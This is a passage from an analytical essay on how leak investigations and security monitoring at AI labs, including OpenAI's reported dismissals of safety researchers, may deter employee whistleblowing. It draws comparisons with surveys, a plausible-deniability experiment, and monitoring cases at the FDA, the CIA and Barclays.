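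Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said that California law protects employees who disclose information to the government or inside their company. It doesn't protect disclosures to private third parties or the press, and in his view it probably shouldn't cover outside safety organisations. He did not judge the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom.

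This probably rules out any claim based on the Signal chats alone. But the researchers also raised concerns inside OpenAI, and the law is more favourable to internal reports. SB 53 covers staff who assess catastrophic risks, and Balesni's conversations with board members might count as protected disclosures if he described a specific and substantial danger, though the letter doesn't say he did. If one of the researchers did make such a report, it would remain protected even if that person had also broken a rule about messaging apps. A court would then have to decide whether the report or the rule violation led to the dismissal.

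The main claims rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | Who makes it | How well it stands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed the three between 28 September and 1 October | Both sides, by their dating | Established |
| Wang opened a sensitive email meant for an executive | The researchers | Admitted, as an accident |
| Security asked to see personal phones and found disappearing messages | *The Wall Street Journal* | Credible reporting, with no published record behind it |
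| The three sent model designs to Greenblatt | OpenAI, as a suspicion | Alleged and denied |
| They gave details of OpenAI's systems to a testing group | Bloomberg's unnamed source | Alleged, with permission in dispute |
| One of them was The Information's source | Nobody, in public | All three deny it |
| OpenAI dismissed them for "prioritizing safety" | Balesni | Alleged, and OpenAI denies it |

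### How far the search reached

The three were never anonymous. They had published research on monitoring models under their own names and argued openly for such monitoring inside OpenAI, and Korbak was METR's named contact. Their case is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, is unsafe, or that the company has ever identified or tried to identify someone who used it.

OpenAI's search began with a news article and moved from the company's systems to the employees' own devices. California law seems to allow an employer to ask for relevant personal content in a misconduct investigation, so OpenAI may have been within its rights. OpenAI hasn't said what would have happened to someone who refused, but an employee suspected of leaking isn't in a good position to refuse.

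Such a search could expose an employee who had reported a concern anonymously, even if they had nothing to do with the leak. Suppose 24 people had read a document about Astra, security asked all of them to unlock their phones, and one had reported a safety problem to the AI Office or consulted a lawyer. Investigators looking for a journalist's name might find that person's messages, and no promise about the hotline's metadata would have prevented it.

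Investigators who suspect contact with one person could reduce this danger by asking to see only the chat with that person. Published accounts don't establish how much of each phone OpenAI's staff looked at, or whether they agreed on any limits beforehand.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

In an earlier leak investigation, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as The Information first reported. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety.

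Aschenbrenner gave his side in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, which Transformer summarises in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights and most important methods. Colleagues and some senior staff mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later the company suffered a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security, and HR gave him an official warning.

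Some months later, a lawyer questioned him. By his account, the lawyer asked about his opinions on AI progress and on whether government should be involved, what he had been doing when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. He also told Patel that OpenAI had found the file it accused him of leaking by going through his messages and documents from his time there.

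That file was about preparing for more advanced AI, and he had shared it with three outside researchers for comments. Aschenbrenner said that such sharing was normal at OpenAI at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential, the company reportedly pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2027 or 2028. He answered that OpenAI had already published a goal of solving alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) within four years. A reader could have worked out the planning date from that goal, though the two aren't quite the same.

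According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told *The New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's dismissal was not connected with the memo. Aschenbrenner says that the company told him the opposite when it fired him, and that without the memo he would have received another warning. Both accounts can be right only if someone at the meeting gave a reason that the company later disowned. A written statement of reasons from the day he was fired would help settle the question.

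The law at the time gave Aschenbrenner little protection. California protected employees who internally reported suspected lawbreaking, but poor security isn't necessarily illegal. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, might protect the author of a similar memo if they worked on catastrophic risks and had described a specific danger from stolen weights.

Both OpenAI cases depended on permission that nobody seems to have written down. Aschenbrenner called his sharing normal "at the time", and the 2026 letter defends its authors by citing the norms "of the time". The 2024 search reportedly found the document and the names of its recipients, about as much as company records can ever provide, but the two sides still disagreed about whether sharing it was allowed. A lab that recorded its approvals for outside contact as carefully as it records file access would have fewer of these disputes and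 could clear people more quickly.

### When a justified search becomes a pretext

Critics of both dismissals suspect that the company opened an investigation for a good reason, directed it at the people who had been objecting, and punished whatever it found. In California, a dismissal changes the terms of someone's job enough to support a retaliation claim, but a search alone probably doesn't. Some critics therefore go too far, as a matter of law, when they say a search becomes retaliation as soon as the company selects people by their dissent. The more useful test is whether the company would have looked for the same violation, and punished it as severely, in someone who had never objected.

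An investigation can single out people who raised safety concerns even if every violation it finds is real. Suppose 400 employees know about a model's design, 40 of them have openly criticised it, and 30% of critics and non-critics alike have discussed work with outsiders on an unapproved app. If security searches only the critics' phones, it will find about 12 violations, and everyone it punishes will be a critic. If it searches 40 of the 400 employees' phones at random, it will also find about 12 violations, but only about one will be a critic's. In either case, the company could truthfully say that it dismissed people for breaking a rule.

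The US Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Two supervisors who resented a technician's Army Reserve duties accused him of breaking workplace rules, and a personnel executive who did not share their hostility dismissed him. The Court held that an employer can be liable in such a case if the supervisors intended the dismissal and their actions were a proximate cause of it. The case concerned a law protecting military service, but the reasoning carries over fairly well to leak investigations. If an employee was investigated because of someone's hostility, the problem remains even when the person who makes the final decision is neutral.

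An investigator who isn't hostile to dissenters is harder to judge. Anyone looking for a leaker will ask who had a motive. When the leaked story is that a new model is harder to monitor, the people with the clearest motive are those who argued against such models, so a list of people with a motive will be nearly the same as a list of dissenters. The investigator may sincerely believe that the list has nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

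Labs should still avoid starting from motive. Open criticism is poor evidence of leaking, because someone who plans to leak has a reason to keep quiet in meetings, and someone who complains to the board has at least tried the approved route. Treating criticism as a clue also makes every open critic a suspect in every later leak on the subject. Investigators should start instead with records of who had the leaked details or who was in contact with the journalist, since they can check these without considering what an employee believes.

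All three people dismissed in 2026 were safety advocates. How strongly this suggests that they were targeted for their advocacy depends on which group of employees security started with. If it started with all 400 employees above, the chance that three picked at random would all be among the 40 critics is about 1 in 1,070. If it started with 25 people who were in regular contact with outside safety groups, and 15 of them were critics, the chance would be about 1 in 5. It is reasonable to examine contact with outsiders after a leak, and safety researchers have a lot of it.

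Evidence of pretext would include investigators asking about opinions instead of conduct or widening the search without a new finding, or colleagues keeping their jobs after using Signal in the same way. A record dated before the first phone request, showing that security chose people by their access to the leaked details, would be strong evidence against pretext. So would messages that plainly contained restricted designs, or dismissals for the same conduct of staff who had never criticised the company.

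By these tests, Aschenbrenner's account is the more troubling of the two, if it is accurate. He says that a lawyer asked whether his team was loyal to the company, which would not help trace a document, and that OpenAI itself cited his memo to the board. But nearly all of the evidence comes from him, and he has an obvious interest in the matter.

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI reportedly gave Korbak and Wang different reasons, which may mean that it was searching for grounds or simply that they had done different things. Criticism was also common at the company. According to the researchers' letter, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so dissent alone can't explain why the company picked these three, although they were more prominent than most. It would help most to know everyone whose phone security asked to see. The charge of pretext would be much weaker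 if they included engineers who knew the Astra design and had never objected to anything. If security asked only these three, OpenAI would need to show what led to them before anyone had read their messages.

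## Whether monitoring stops employees from reporting

Monitoring doesn't stop all disclosure at the leading labs. OpenAI's phone searches became public in late October 2026. A month later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff who thought some models were too dangerous to release. It is much harder to establish how much disclosure monitoring does stop, because employees who decide to say nothing leave no reports to count.

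The claim that monitoring deters reports has four steps. Employees know that the company monitors them, they believe it would use the records to identify who wrote a report, they fear the consequences, and so they stay silent or take the concern elsewhere. Evidence for one step can't establish the whole claim, because some people drop out at each step. In a hypothetical group of 100 employees with a safety concern, if 90 know about the monitoring, 54 of those expect the company to search for the author, 27 of those fear the consequences, and half of the 27 keep quiet, then monitoring has silenced 13 or 14 people.

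### What lab employees know and expect

The most relevant data on lab staff come from a survey by AIWI. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results around August 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. AIWI sent a separate survey link for each company through its network and directly to individuals, and also invited responses publicly. It collected no names.

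Among respondents whose companies claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% did not know it existed or where to find it. More than 90% of respondents knew of no organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge a risk, and none was confident that a government would understand a concern or act on it.

Koch gave no sample size. If only 20 people had answered, 55% would be 11 people, and the true share could plausibly be anything from a third to three quarters. The recruitment also biases the results, in different directions. People in the network of a whistleblowing charity are more likely than their colleagues to have heard of such charities, so the 90% figure may well be too low. People who distrust their employer may be more eager to answer, which would exaggerate the distrust.

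The results Koch listed are relevant to monitoring, though none was about it. Access logs can't deter employees from using a hotline they have never heard of. If half the staff don't know about the hotline, advertising it might produce more reports than any change to the logs. Employees who do know about the official channels may still not trust them. One respondent, whose words AIWI rephrased, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A manager who only suspects that an employee wrote a report can impose consequences of that kind.

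AIWI has since designed a second survey with Coventry University, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. AIWI asks people on work devices to switch to their own, so it evidently thinks monitoring could affect who responds. The staff most afraid of monitoring may still not take part, in which case the results would understate staff's fear of it.

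AIWI also has to keep out impostors, and does so partly by asking questions that only an insider could answer. It promises "no metadata collection" but elsewhere says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to check that respondents are genuine. These statements can't both be completely true, and a cautious employee who notices this may reasonably abandon the survey.

Executives may misjudge how safe their staff feel reporting problems. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at ordinary companies. Three in ten employees feared retaliation if they told their company about AI behaving harmfully or unethically, but 90% of executives thought staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

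### Other reasons for silence

Employees have reasons besides monitoring to fear speaking up. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. The 82% is a poor estimate of lost safety reports, because it includes concerns about capability and accuracy, and because someone who says nothing in a meeting can still write to a hotline afterwards.

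The fear of losing equity is realistic. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Secrecy rules can also keep employees from speaking up. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) described growing frustration among Google DeepMind staff in London with legally binding restrictions on what they may say. Staff may also hold back to protect the company. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a record that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly could later help to prove negligence.

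Employees also learn from what happens to colleagues. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, as saying he was told he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". AIWI followed six people who raised concerns under their own names. One still works for the company concerned, three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one won a legal case but cannot find work.

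Monitoring still matters when employees cite other fears, because a company has to identify an anonymous author before it can blacklist them or withhold their shares. Monitoring makes those fears realistic for someone who would otherwise be safe. An employee who kept quiet because of the logs might therefore answer "losing my equity" when a survey asks why. Researchers would learn more by asking whether the employee would have reported if the company had been unable to search its records.

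### What lists of known cases can show

AIWI selected 30 anonymous cases and classed 16 of them as AI safety. The cases prove that some insiders speak despite monitoring, but they can't show what share of insiders do. AIWI could have listed the same 16 safety cases if there had been only 16 potential disclosures and monitoring deterred none of them, or if there had been 160 and monitoring deterred nine in ten.

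AIWI points out that these cases, from a single year, outnumber the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. That could mean fear is driving people to hide their names, or that they have grown bolder. It could also mean the labs have more staff and more journalists covering them, or that AIWI looked harder.

The 16 cases are also varied. One concerns delays in financing OpenAI's data centres, and another concerns subpoenas to nonprofit critics, whose leaders spoke under their own names. A third came mainly from a former Pentagon official, whom no AI lab was monitoring. Several others relied partly or wholly on former employees, who no longer used company laptops.

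For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and filled in 58 fields for each. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases. Whistleblowers feared retaliation in 13 of the 18 cases where the evidence was clear enough to judge.

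Random selection doesn't remove the bias in the lists. Everyone on them reported successfully, so the 13 people who were afraid all reported anyway. Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity, and Beri and Baker think this is partly because famous cases usually involve a famous person. All 30 of AIWI's cases are anonymous because AIWI looked for anonymous cases. Neither 13% nor 100% is an estimate of how many whistleblowers want to stay anonymous.

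Two of the four who sought anonymity, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it. That is discouraging, but four cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

### An experiment on deniability

Unlike these lists, a controlled experiment can change how safe people are and measure how many more of them speak. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Callers asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, the survey system automatically changed a random share of "no" answers to "yes", so anyone in that group with a recorded complaint could plausibly deny having made it.

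The researchers can still estimate the true total. If the system changes a share g of the "no" answers and a share r of all recorded answers is "yes", the share who really complained is:

(r − g) ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose g is 20% and 24% of the recorded answers are "yes". Then 5% of workers really complained, and a manager who sees a worker's recorded "yes" can be only about 21% sure that the worker complained.

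This protection had a large effect. The rates below are from *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (VoxDev, 2023), where the researchers explained their results.

| Supervisor's behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Reported with deniability | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 13.6% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% | 290% |
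| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% | 271% |

The increases don't exactly match the rates because Boudreau and colleagues estimated the increases separately, controlling for the other changes they tested. One of those changes was leaving out the questions that identified a worker's team and supervisor. That alone had little effect, apart from a marginally significant rise in reports of physical harassment. The callers had phoned the workers, so they knew who they were talking to even without those questions. Similarly, a hotline form without a name field only partly protects an employee who fills it in on a company laptop.

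Boudreau and colleagues also explain why the system has to alter the answers itself. In an older method, respondents secretly roll a die that tells them whether to answer truthfully or just say "yes", but many ignore the die and give the safest answer.

The experiment is good evidence that fear of exposure suppresses reports, but the size of the effect may be different at AI labs. Garment workers with precarious jobs have more to fear from a supervisor than a researcher with offers from rival companies does. The callers asked every worker a question, whereas a hotline depends on somebody choosing to write. Software can also invent a "yes" but not a convincing account of a failed safety test. A lab could still use the method in a regular staff poll that asks, for instance, whether the respondent's team skipped a required test that quarter.

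**Neither this experiment nor any of the surveys tests security monitoring at an AI lab.** A lab could test this by introducing a binding limit on log searches in half of its teams first, then comparing how many reports each half files. Even a large lab would struggle to detect a modest effect. If each half had 1,500 staff and 2% of them normally reported in a year, the lab would probably detect a doubling of that rate, but would miss a rise to 3% more often than not.

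### Reports that go elsewhere

Monitoring may redirect some reports instead of suppressing them. Most whistleblowers report internally first, and Koch cited SEC figures showing that more than 70% of the people who came to the agency had done so. In Beri and Baker's sample, though, half of the first reports and at least 83% of the final ones went to someone outside the organisation. If access logs make the internal hotline seem unsafe, some employees may go outside sooner.

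If monitoring leads employees to report to a regulator instead of an internal hotline, that could be an improvement, since a regulator can compel a lab to act and a hotline can't. A lab that counted only hotline reports would then overestimate the harm from its monitoring. But the AIWI survey suggests that regulators would not receive all the reports that the hotline loses, because no respondent had confidence in governments. Some saw a journalist as their only option. The survey predates the AI Office's secure inbox, which opened in November 2025 and may have changed some minds.

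Logs can also expose an employee who reports to a regulator. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, note that a company suddenly facing an audit can guess that someone reported it. If few employees had access to the relevant information, the company can also guess who. They propose that regulators choose whom to audit partly at random, so that an audit doesn't prove there was a report.

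In the guarantee, a number, δ, limits what a company can learn about any one report. Whatever test the company applies to the sequence of audits, its probability of detecting a real report is at most δ higher than its probability of raising a false alarm. If δ is 0.1, a company that starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether a particular report exists can raise that to at most 55%. The protection weakens if the same person reports repeatedly, and for three reports the limit is 3δ.

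A regulator can meet this standard by adding random noise to a running count of reports. In Richter and Kusner's simulations, this worked much better than the more obvious method of ignoring the reports most of the time and picking a company at random. They prove that the random method wastes nearly all of the information in the reports. With ten companies and a δ of 0.1, the regulator would audit the most-reported company at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

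The guarantee covers only the choice of whom to audit. If the auditors then ask for a specific evaluation document, the company can look up who opened it.

### How logs can help a reporting employee

Logs can also help an employee who reports misconduct. If an employee anonymously alleges that a manager altered a test result, the document's version history can show what changed and when. Investigators can confirm the allegation without checking who read the document, so they may believe an employee they can't question. Without this record, the company could more easily dismiss the report as a rumour.

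Timing is often the best evidence of retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and they write that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation. In a dispute like this, records could show whether the company began examining the employee's conduct before the objection, which would support the company, or right after it, which would support the employee.

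A log of past searches can also disprove a company's claim that it did not know who wrote an anonymous report. Some whistleblowers avoid that dispute by giving up anonymity. Beri and Baker suggest that going public can deter retaliation, because outsiders can then see it happen. Logs can also clear employees who never reported anything but whom investigators wrongly suspect.

The weakness of this argument is that the lab owns the logs. An employee usually has to sue to see them, and by then they may no longer exist. If a lab keeps search records for 180 days and dismisses the author seven months after looking them up, the record of that search will already have been deleted, unless a legal claim obliged the lab to preserve it.

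Version histories, inquiry dates and records of past searches would be just as useful to the employee if security staff needed outside approval for every search for an author's name.

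## What happened when security staff met whistleblowers at US agencies and at Barclays

No AI lab has published a full account of a leak investigation, but inspectors general, congressional staff and bank regulators have documented searches at three organisations outside AI. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), managers looking for a leaker collected their scientists' messages to Congress. At the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), security officers doing routine monitoring obtained emails from an official whose job was to protect whistleblowers. At Barclays, a British bank, the chief executive wanted to know who had written letters criticising him.

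### The FDA and its own scientists

Scientists in the FDA's medical device centre had complained since 2007 that managers were approving unsafe devices. They went to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives whistleblower complaints from federal staff. *The New York Times* then ran articles in January 2009 and March 2010 that drew on confidential files about devices under review. On 16 April 2010, lawyers for GE Healthcare complained that the second article had revealed its application to use a scanner for colon cancer screening. Disclosing a manufacturer's trade secrets can be a crime, so the FDA had good reason to investigate. Six days after the complaint, it was monitoring the laptop of Robert Smith, a medical officer whose internal comments the article had quoted.

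Two reports from February 2014 describe what followed. The Office of Inspector General at Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, produced *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014). *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014) is a House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee report that congressional staff wrote for Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Chuck Grassley.

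It is hard to establish who ordered the monitoring. Jeffrey Shuren, the centre's director, asked his executive officer, Ruth McKee, how they might identify the source. He testified that the chief information officer, Lori Davis, then authorised the monitoring. Davis remembered only answering a technical question: "Ruth said, 'Can you?' And we said, 'Yes, we can.'" The head of information security called himself "a pass through" between the two sides. The committees' staff found no written authorisation, but Shuren told the inspector general that he had known of the monitoring and approved it.

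The case reached the computer staff partly because of a rule meant to protect whistleblowers. According to Shuren, after Grassley objected to earlier inquiries, the FDA's commissioner told the Office of Internal Affairs not to investigate employees who had made allegations against the agency. The rule applied only to that office's trained investigators, and the work went instead to two information-security contractors who received no legal guidance about what they could collect.

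The contractors used two programs, Spector 360 and EnCase. Spector 360 took a screenshot every five seconds, up to 5,760 in an eight-hour day, and logged every keystroke, including passwords. EnCase copied hard drives and any memory stick plugged into the computer. The contractors used it to recover files that a scientist had deleted from a personal stick before connecting it. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had opened the keystroke logs or signed in to a scientist's private email. Neither was needed to read Gmail and Yahoo messages, because the screenshots showed any that appeared on the screen.

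McKee gave the contractors one page of search terms, including the word "colonography", the format of the FDA's file numbers for device applications, and the names of six colleagues whose reports managers suspected Smith of ghostwriting. Spector could not limit its recording to these terms, so it recorded everything, and the contractors searched tens of thousands of screenshots for relevant material. The screenshots captured messages to congressional staff and to the scientists' lawyers, and draft complaints to the Office of Special Counsel with editing notes in the margins.

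On 3 June 2010, the contractors sent Davis and the head of information security an interim report, which McKee also read. It sorted people into groups, including an "ancillary" group for outsiders that listed a member of Congress and congressional staff. By the end of the month, the FDA was monitoring four more scientists, partly because of what it had found on Smith's computer. All four had been on McKee's original list, so managers had linked them to Smith before the monitoring of Smith's computer began.

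#### What the monitoring found

The FDA never established who had given the files to *The New York Times*. One reason is that the leak happened before the software began recording the scientists' activity. McKee testified that she understood there was no technical way to examine past activity. One of the contractors testified that his firm could have searched old email on the FDA's servers, but that to his knowledge nobody did so for Smith. The other contractor told the inspector general that people usually send such material through personal webmail, which leaves little trace on an employer's systems.

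That answer explains why old messages might not have helped, but it doesn't explain why the FDA didn't check its access logs. After a separate leak in October 2009, the centre had audited its document system to see who had opened the files in question. The audit led managers to send four names to the inspector general's office, and it identified Smith as the only person who had opened the files without a valid reason. According to the House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee, nobody ran a similar audit after the 2010 article. An audit would have been far less intrusive than photographing a person's screen for weeks.

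The monitoring led the centre to conclude that scientists had made other disclosures, emailing confidential details of devices to a colleague who had left the FDA. In spring 2011 it wrote to several manufacturers to apologise. The search for a newspaper's source ended with penalties for something else, as one did at OpenAI in 2026. The FDA put Smith on leave in July 2010 and let his contract expire. Of the other four scientists, one's appointment lapsed, one lost a commission in the public health service, one received notice of removal but later returned on a temporary appointment, and one kept working there.

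In May 2010, the inspector general's office declined the FDA's request to investigate the leak because it saw no evidence of a crime and thought whistleblower law might protect the disclosures. The refusal did not stop the FDA, which kept monitoring Smith and began monitoring three of the other scientists six weeks later.

In May 2012, a contractor that the department had asked to prepare the monitoring records for printing put about 80,000 pages on a public website for six days. The pages included the scientists' confidential complaints, which no official had decided to release. The order form for the job was marked "no" for personal information. The National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, found the files with a Google search.

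#### Where the two reviews disagreed

The inspector general considered the FDA's concern about leaks reasonable and noted that a login banner told staff they had no right to privacy. The investigators found no evidence that the FDA had used the software to target messages to Congress. They thought the main failure was that nobody had asked a lawyer beforehand whether such broad tools were lawful or necessary. The only legal memo they found was an unfinished draft written after the monitoring had begun.

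The House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee went further, concluding that the surveillance was unlawful where it captured communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, and that it looked like retaliation. Both reviews have limits. The inspector general did not judge the legality, because the scientists were suing, and could not interview Davis or the scientists. Grassley was hardly neutral, since the FDA had captured messages from his staff.

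They also disagreed about the remedy. In September 2013, the FDA issued an interim policy that required written approval from one of three senior officials, consultation with lawyers, and limits on the time and scope of any monitoring. The inspector general was satisfied, but the committees' staff objected that officials could still read protected messages. They wanted the FDA to filter those messages out and forbid anyone to keep or share them. The objection is a good one, because Shuren had approved the monitoring in 2010, and there is little reason to think that putting his approval in writing would have kept the scientists' complaints out of the screenshots.

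### The Special Counsel's guidance

The FDA affair prompted the first government-wide advice on the subject. In *Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies*, VanRoekel and Bershteyn (2012) sent federal agencies a two-page memo by Carolyn Lerner, head of the Office of Special Counsel. Lerner accepted that monitoring can be lawful and useful, but she called monitoring "specifically designed to target" protected disclosures to her office or to inspectors general "highly problematic". An agency could face a finding of retaliation if it deliberately targeted an employee's complaint, including a draft, or searched an employee's files simply because the employee had made a protected disclosure.

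Lerner's memo restrains an agency that intends to spy on whistleblowers, but it does much less to restrain one that records everything. The FDA could have argued that it complied even while its Spector software was taking screenshots of a draft complaint every five seconds, because it had set out to find a leaker. Smith could have answered that managers chose to monitor him because of his complaints, but the managers could have pointed to the article that quoted him. The memo also left out disclosures to Congress, and the House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee asked Lerner to add them.

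An inspector general's advice doesn't reliably stop monitoring either. The committees' staff described a second agency, the Federal Maritime Commission, that used the same software on a select group of employees, allegedly people whose opinions contradicted the chairman's. Its inspector general asked managers to stop, citing privacy rules, but they continued.

### The federal insider-threat rules

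In October 2011, after the FDA had begun its monitoring, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in response to Chelsea Manning's disclosure of hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. The order required agencies with classified networks to set up formal programmes for detecting insider threats, and it created the National Insider Threat Task Force to help them. Minimum standards issued in November 2012 required each agency to put a senior official in charge of its programme, monitor what people did on classified networks, and bring together records from offices such as security and personnel. Programme staff also had to be trained in privacy and civil liberties law.

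Under the order, the programmes "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. As with Lerner's memo, much depends on the word "seek". An analyst who finds a protected complaint while looking for a spy hasn't sought to detect it, and the order doesn't specify whether the analyst should then close the file, delete the copy, or tell a supervisor.

Other measures protect intelligence staff after they have blown the whistle. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections* lists a 1998 law, a presidential directive known as PPD-19, and part of a 2014 law. The directive and the 2014 law forbid retaliation, including through a person's security clearance. None of these measures prevents a security office from learning who the whistleblower is.

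Since 2016, private contractors cleared to hold classified information have also had to run insider-threat programmes. An AI lab that does classified government work may therefore have one programme designed under federal rules and another of its own design for the rest of its staff.

### The CIA and the whistleblowing official's email

In March 2014, CIA security officers told Charles McCullough, the inspector general for all the US intelligence agencies, that they had obtained emails between congressional staff and Daniel Meyer, who ran his office's whistleblowing programme. Most of the emails concerned pending or developing whistleblower complaints. McCullough wrote to the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees on 28 March and sent a clarification three days later. *Falsehood shames Clapper, Brennan and pledge to protect whistleblowers*, an opinion column in The Hill, quotes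 his explanation that the inquiry began with "routine counterintelligence (CI) monitoring of Government computer systems".

No named official seems to have ordered a search for whistleblowers, and the CIA has not said publicly which software it used. Security staff put excerpts from the emails into a report for the heads of the CIA's security office and counterintelligence centre. According to the notice quoted in Attkisson's *CIA intercepted Congressional emails about whistleblowers in 2014* (2018), the two heads then briefed the agency's deputy director, its deputy executive director, and the chiefs of staff to the director and deputy director. Some of the complaints these leaders learned about may well have been against their own agency.

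*After CIA Gets Secret Whistleblower Email, Congress Worries About More Spying*, an earlier article in The National Memo, cites unnamed sources as saying that the CIA's inspector general obtained an email Meyer had written to Grassley's office and raised it with McCullough. If so, the email reached a watchdog who should have been especially careful with it.

McCullough defended the collection as "lawful and justified" for counterintelligence. But he feared a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, and he was not confident that congressional staff had understood that the CIA might review their messages to Meyer.

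#### What the senators were told

Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden were already worried about such monitoring. *Senators Demand Answers on Surveillance of Whistleblower Communications with Congress* (Wilmoth, 2014) reported that they issued a statement in June 2014 about plans to monitor people with security clearances continuously. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, replied on 25 July that if monitoring staff learned of a protected disclosure, there was "no intention" of passing it to an agency's leaders as part of an insider-threat programme.

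A congressional staffer later told Attkisson that the letter seemed to mean the CIA would neither keep messages it collected "incidentally" nor pass them up to management. The staffer's word "incidentally" fairly describes the agencies' defence. That defence is plausible for the collection itself, since a system that scans all traffic will pick up some whistleblowers' messages. It doesn't cover the later decisions by someone at the CIA to excerpt the messages, write them up and brief senior officials.

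The Hill's column called Clapper's pledge false and noted that he had received a copy of McCullough's notice four months earlier. The pledge could still be literally true, because it covered insider-threat programmes and the CIA had described its work as counterintelligence monitoring. But a pledge that narrow was almost useless to the senators, who needed to know whether whistleblowers' messages reached the CIA's leaders through any kind of monitoring.

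The notices were secret, so most of the public learned the details of the episode only in November 2018. Grassley had asked for their release in April 2014. Three years later, according to the Congressional Record (2017), he objected to the nominee for CIA general counsel because the agency still hadn't answered. Grassley asked again in October 2018, and within two weeks Michael Atkinson, a new inspector general for the intelligence agencies, had the notices declassified. *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications* (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2018) records that Atkinson shared the senator's concerns and promised to work on protecting whistleblowers' confidentiality during monitoring, though the promise came with no new rule.

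A Just Security commentary argued that the monitoring was probably illegal, because a spending law cuts off the salary of any official who prevents federal employees from contacting Congress. The version of the law it cites took effect nine months after the notices. Similar provisions existed earlier, but it is doubtful that reading a message counts as preventing someone from sending it. The commentary's observation that nobody is known to have lost a job over the episode is better supported. Meyer lost his job in March 2018 after filing a whistleblower complaint himself, but there is no public evidence that the intercepted emails were the cause.

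### Barclays and the anonymous letters

The search at Barclays involved hardly any computer records. In June 2016, the bank received two anonymous letters, one to board members and the other to a senior executive. They criticised the hiring of a senior banker and raised questions about Jes Staley, the chief executive, who had worked with the banker at a previous employer.

Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the letters. Colleagues told him this was inappropriate, and the team stopped. In July he asked whether the matter had been resolved, came to believe he was free to continue, and told security to identify the author of one letter. The team tried to trace the sender through the postage and got help from a US law-enforcement agency, but failed to find the author. Early in 2017, an employee reported the search through the bank's own whistleblowing channel, and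 the board hired a law firm to investigate.

In May 2018, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not accuse him of lacking integrity, and he kept his job. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 and agreed to report to the regulators every year on how it handled whistleblowing. New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million that December. The department found that senior managers had not properly followed whistleblowing procedures and that the bank had governed its whistleblowing programme inadequately.

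The most basic control that failed was the separation between the accused and the investigators. Staley was a subject of the letters and had an obvious conflict of interest, yet the security team would act on his instructions. The first refusal also failed, because it depended on Staley remembering and accepting what colleagues had told him. An order to the security team not to resume without the board's written permission would have worked without his cooperation.

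Since March 2016, British rules had required large banks to appoint a director as whistleblowers' champion, responsible for the independence of the reporting system. Barclays therefore had a champion three months before the letters came, but this could not help if nobody had to consult the champion before trying to find out who wrote them.

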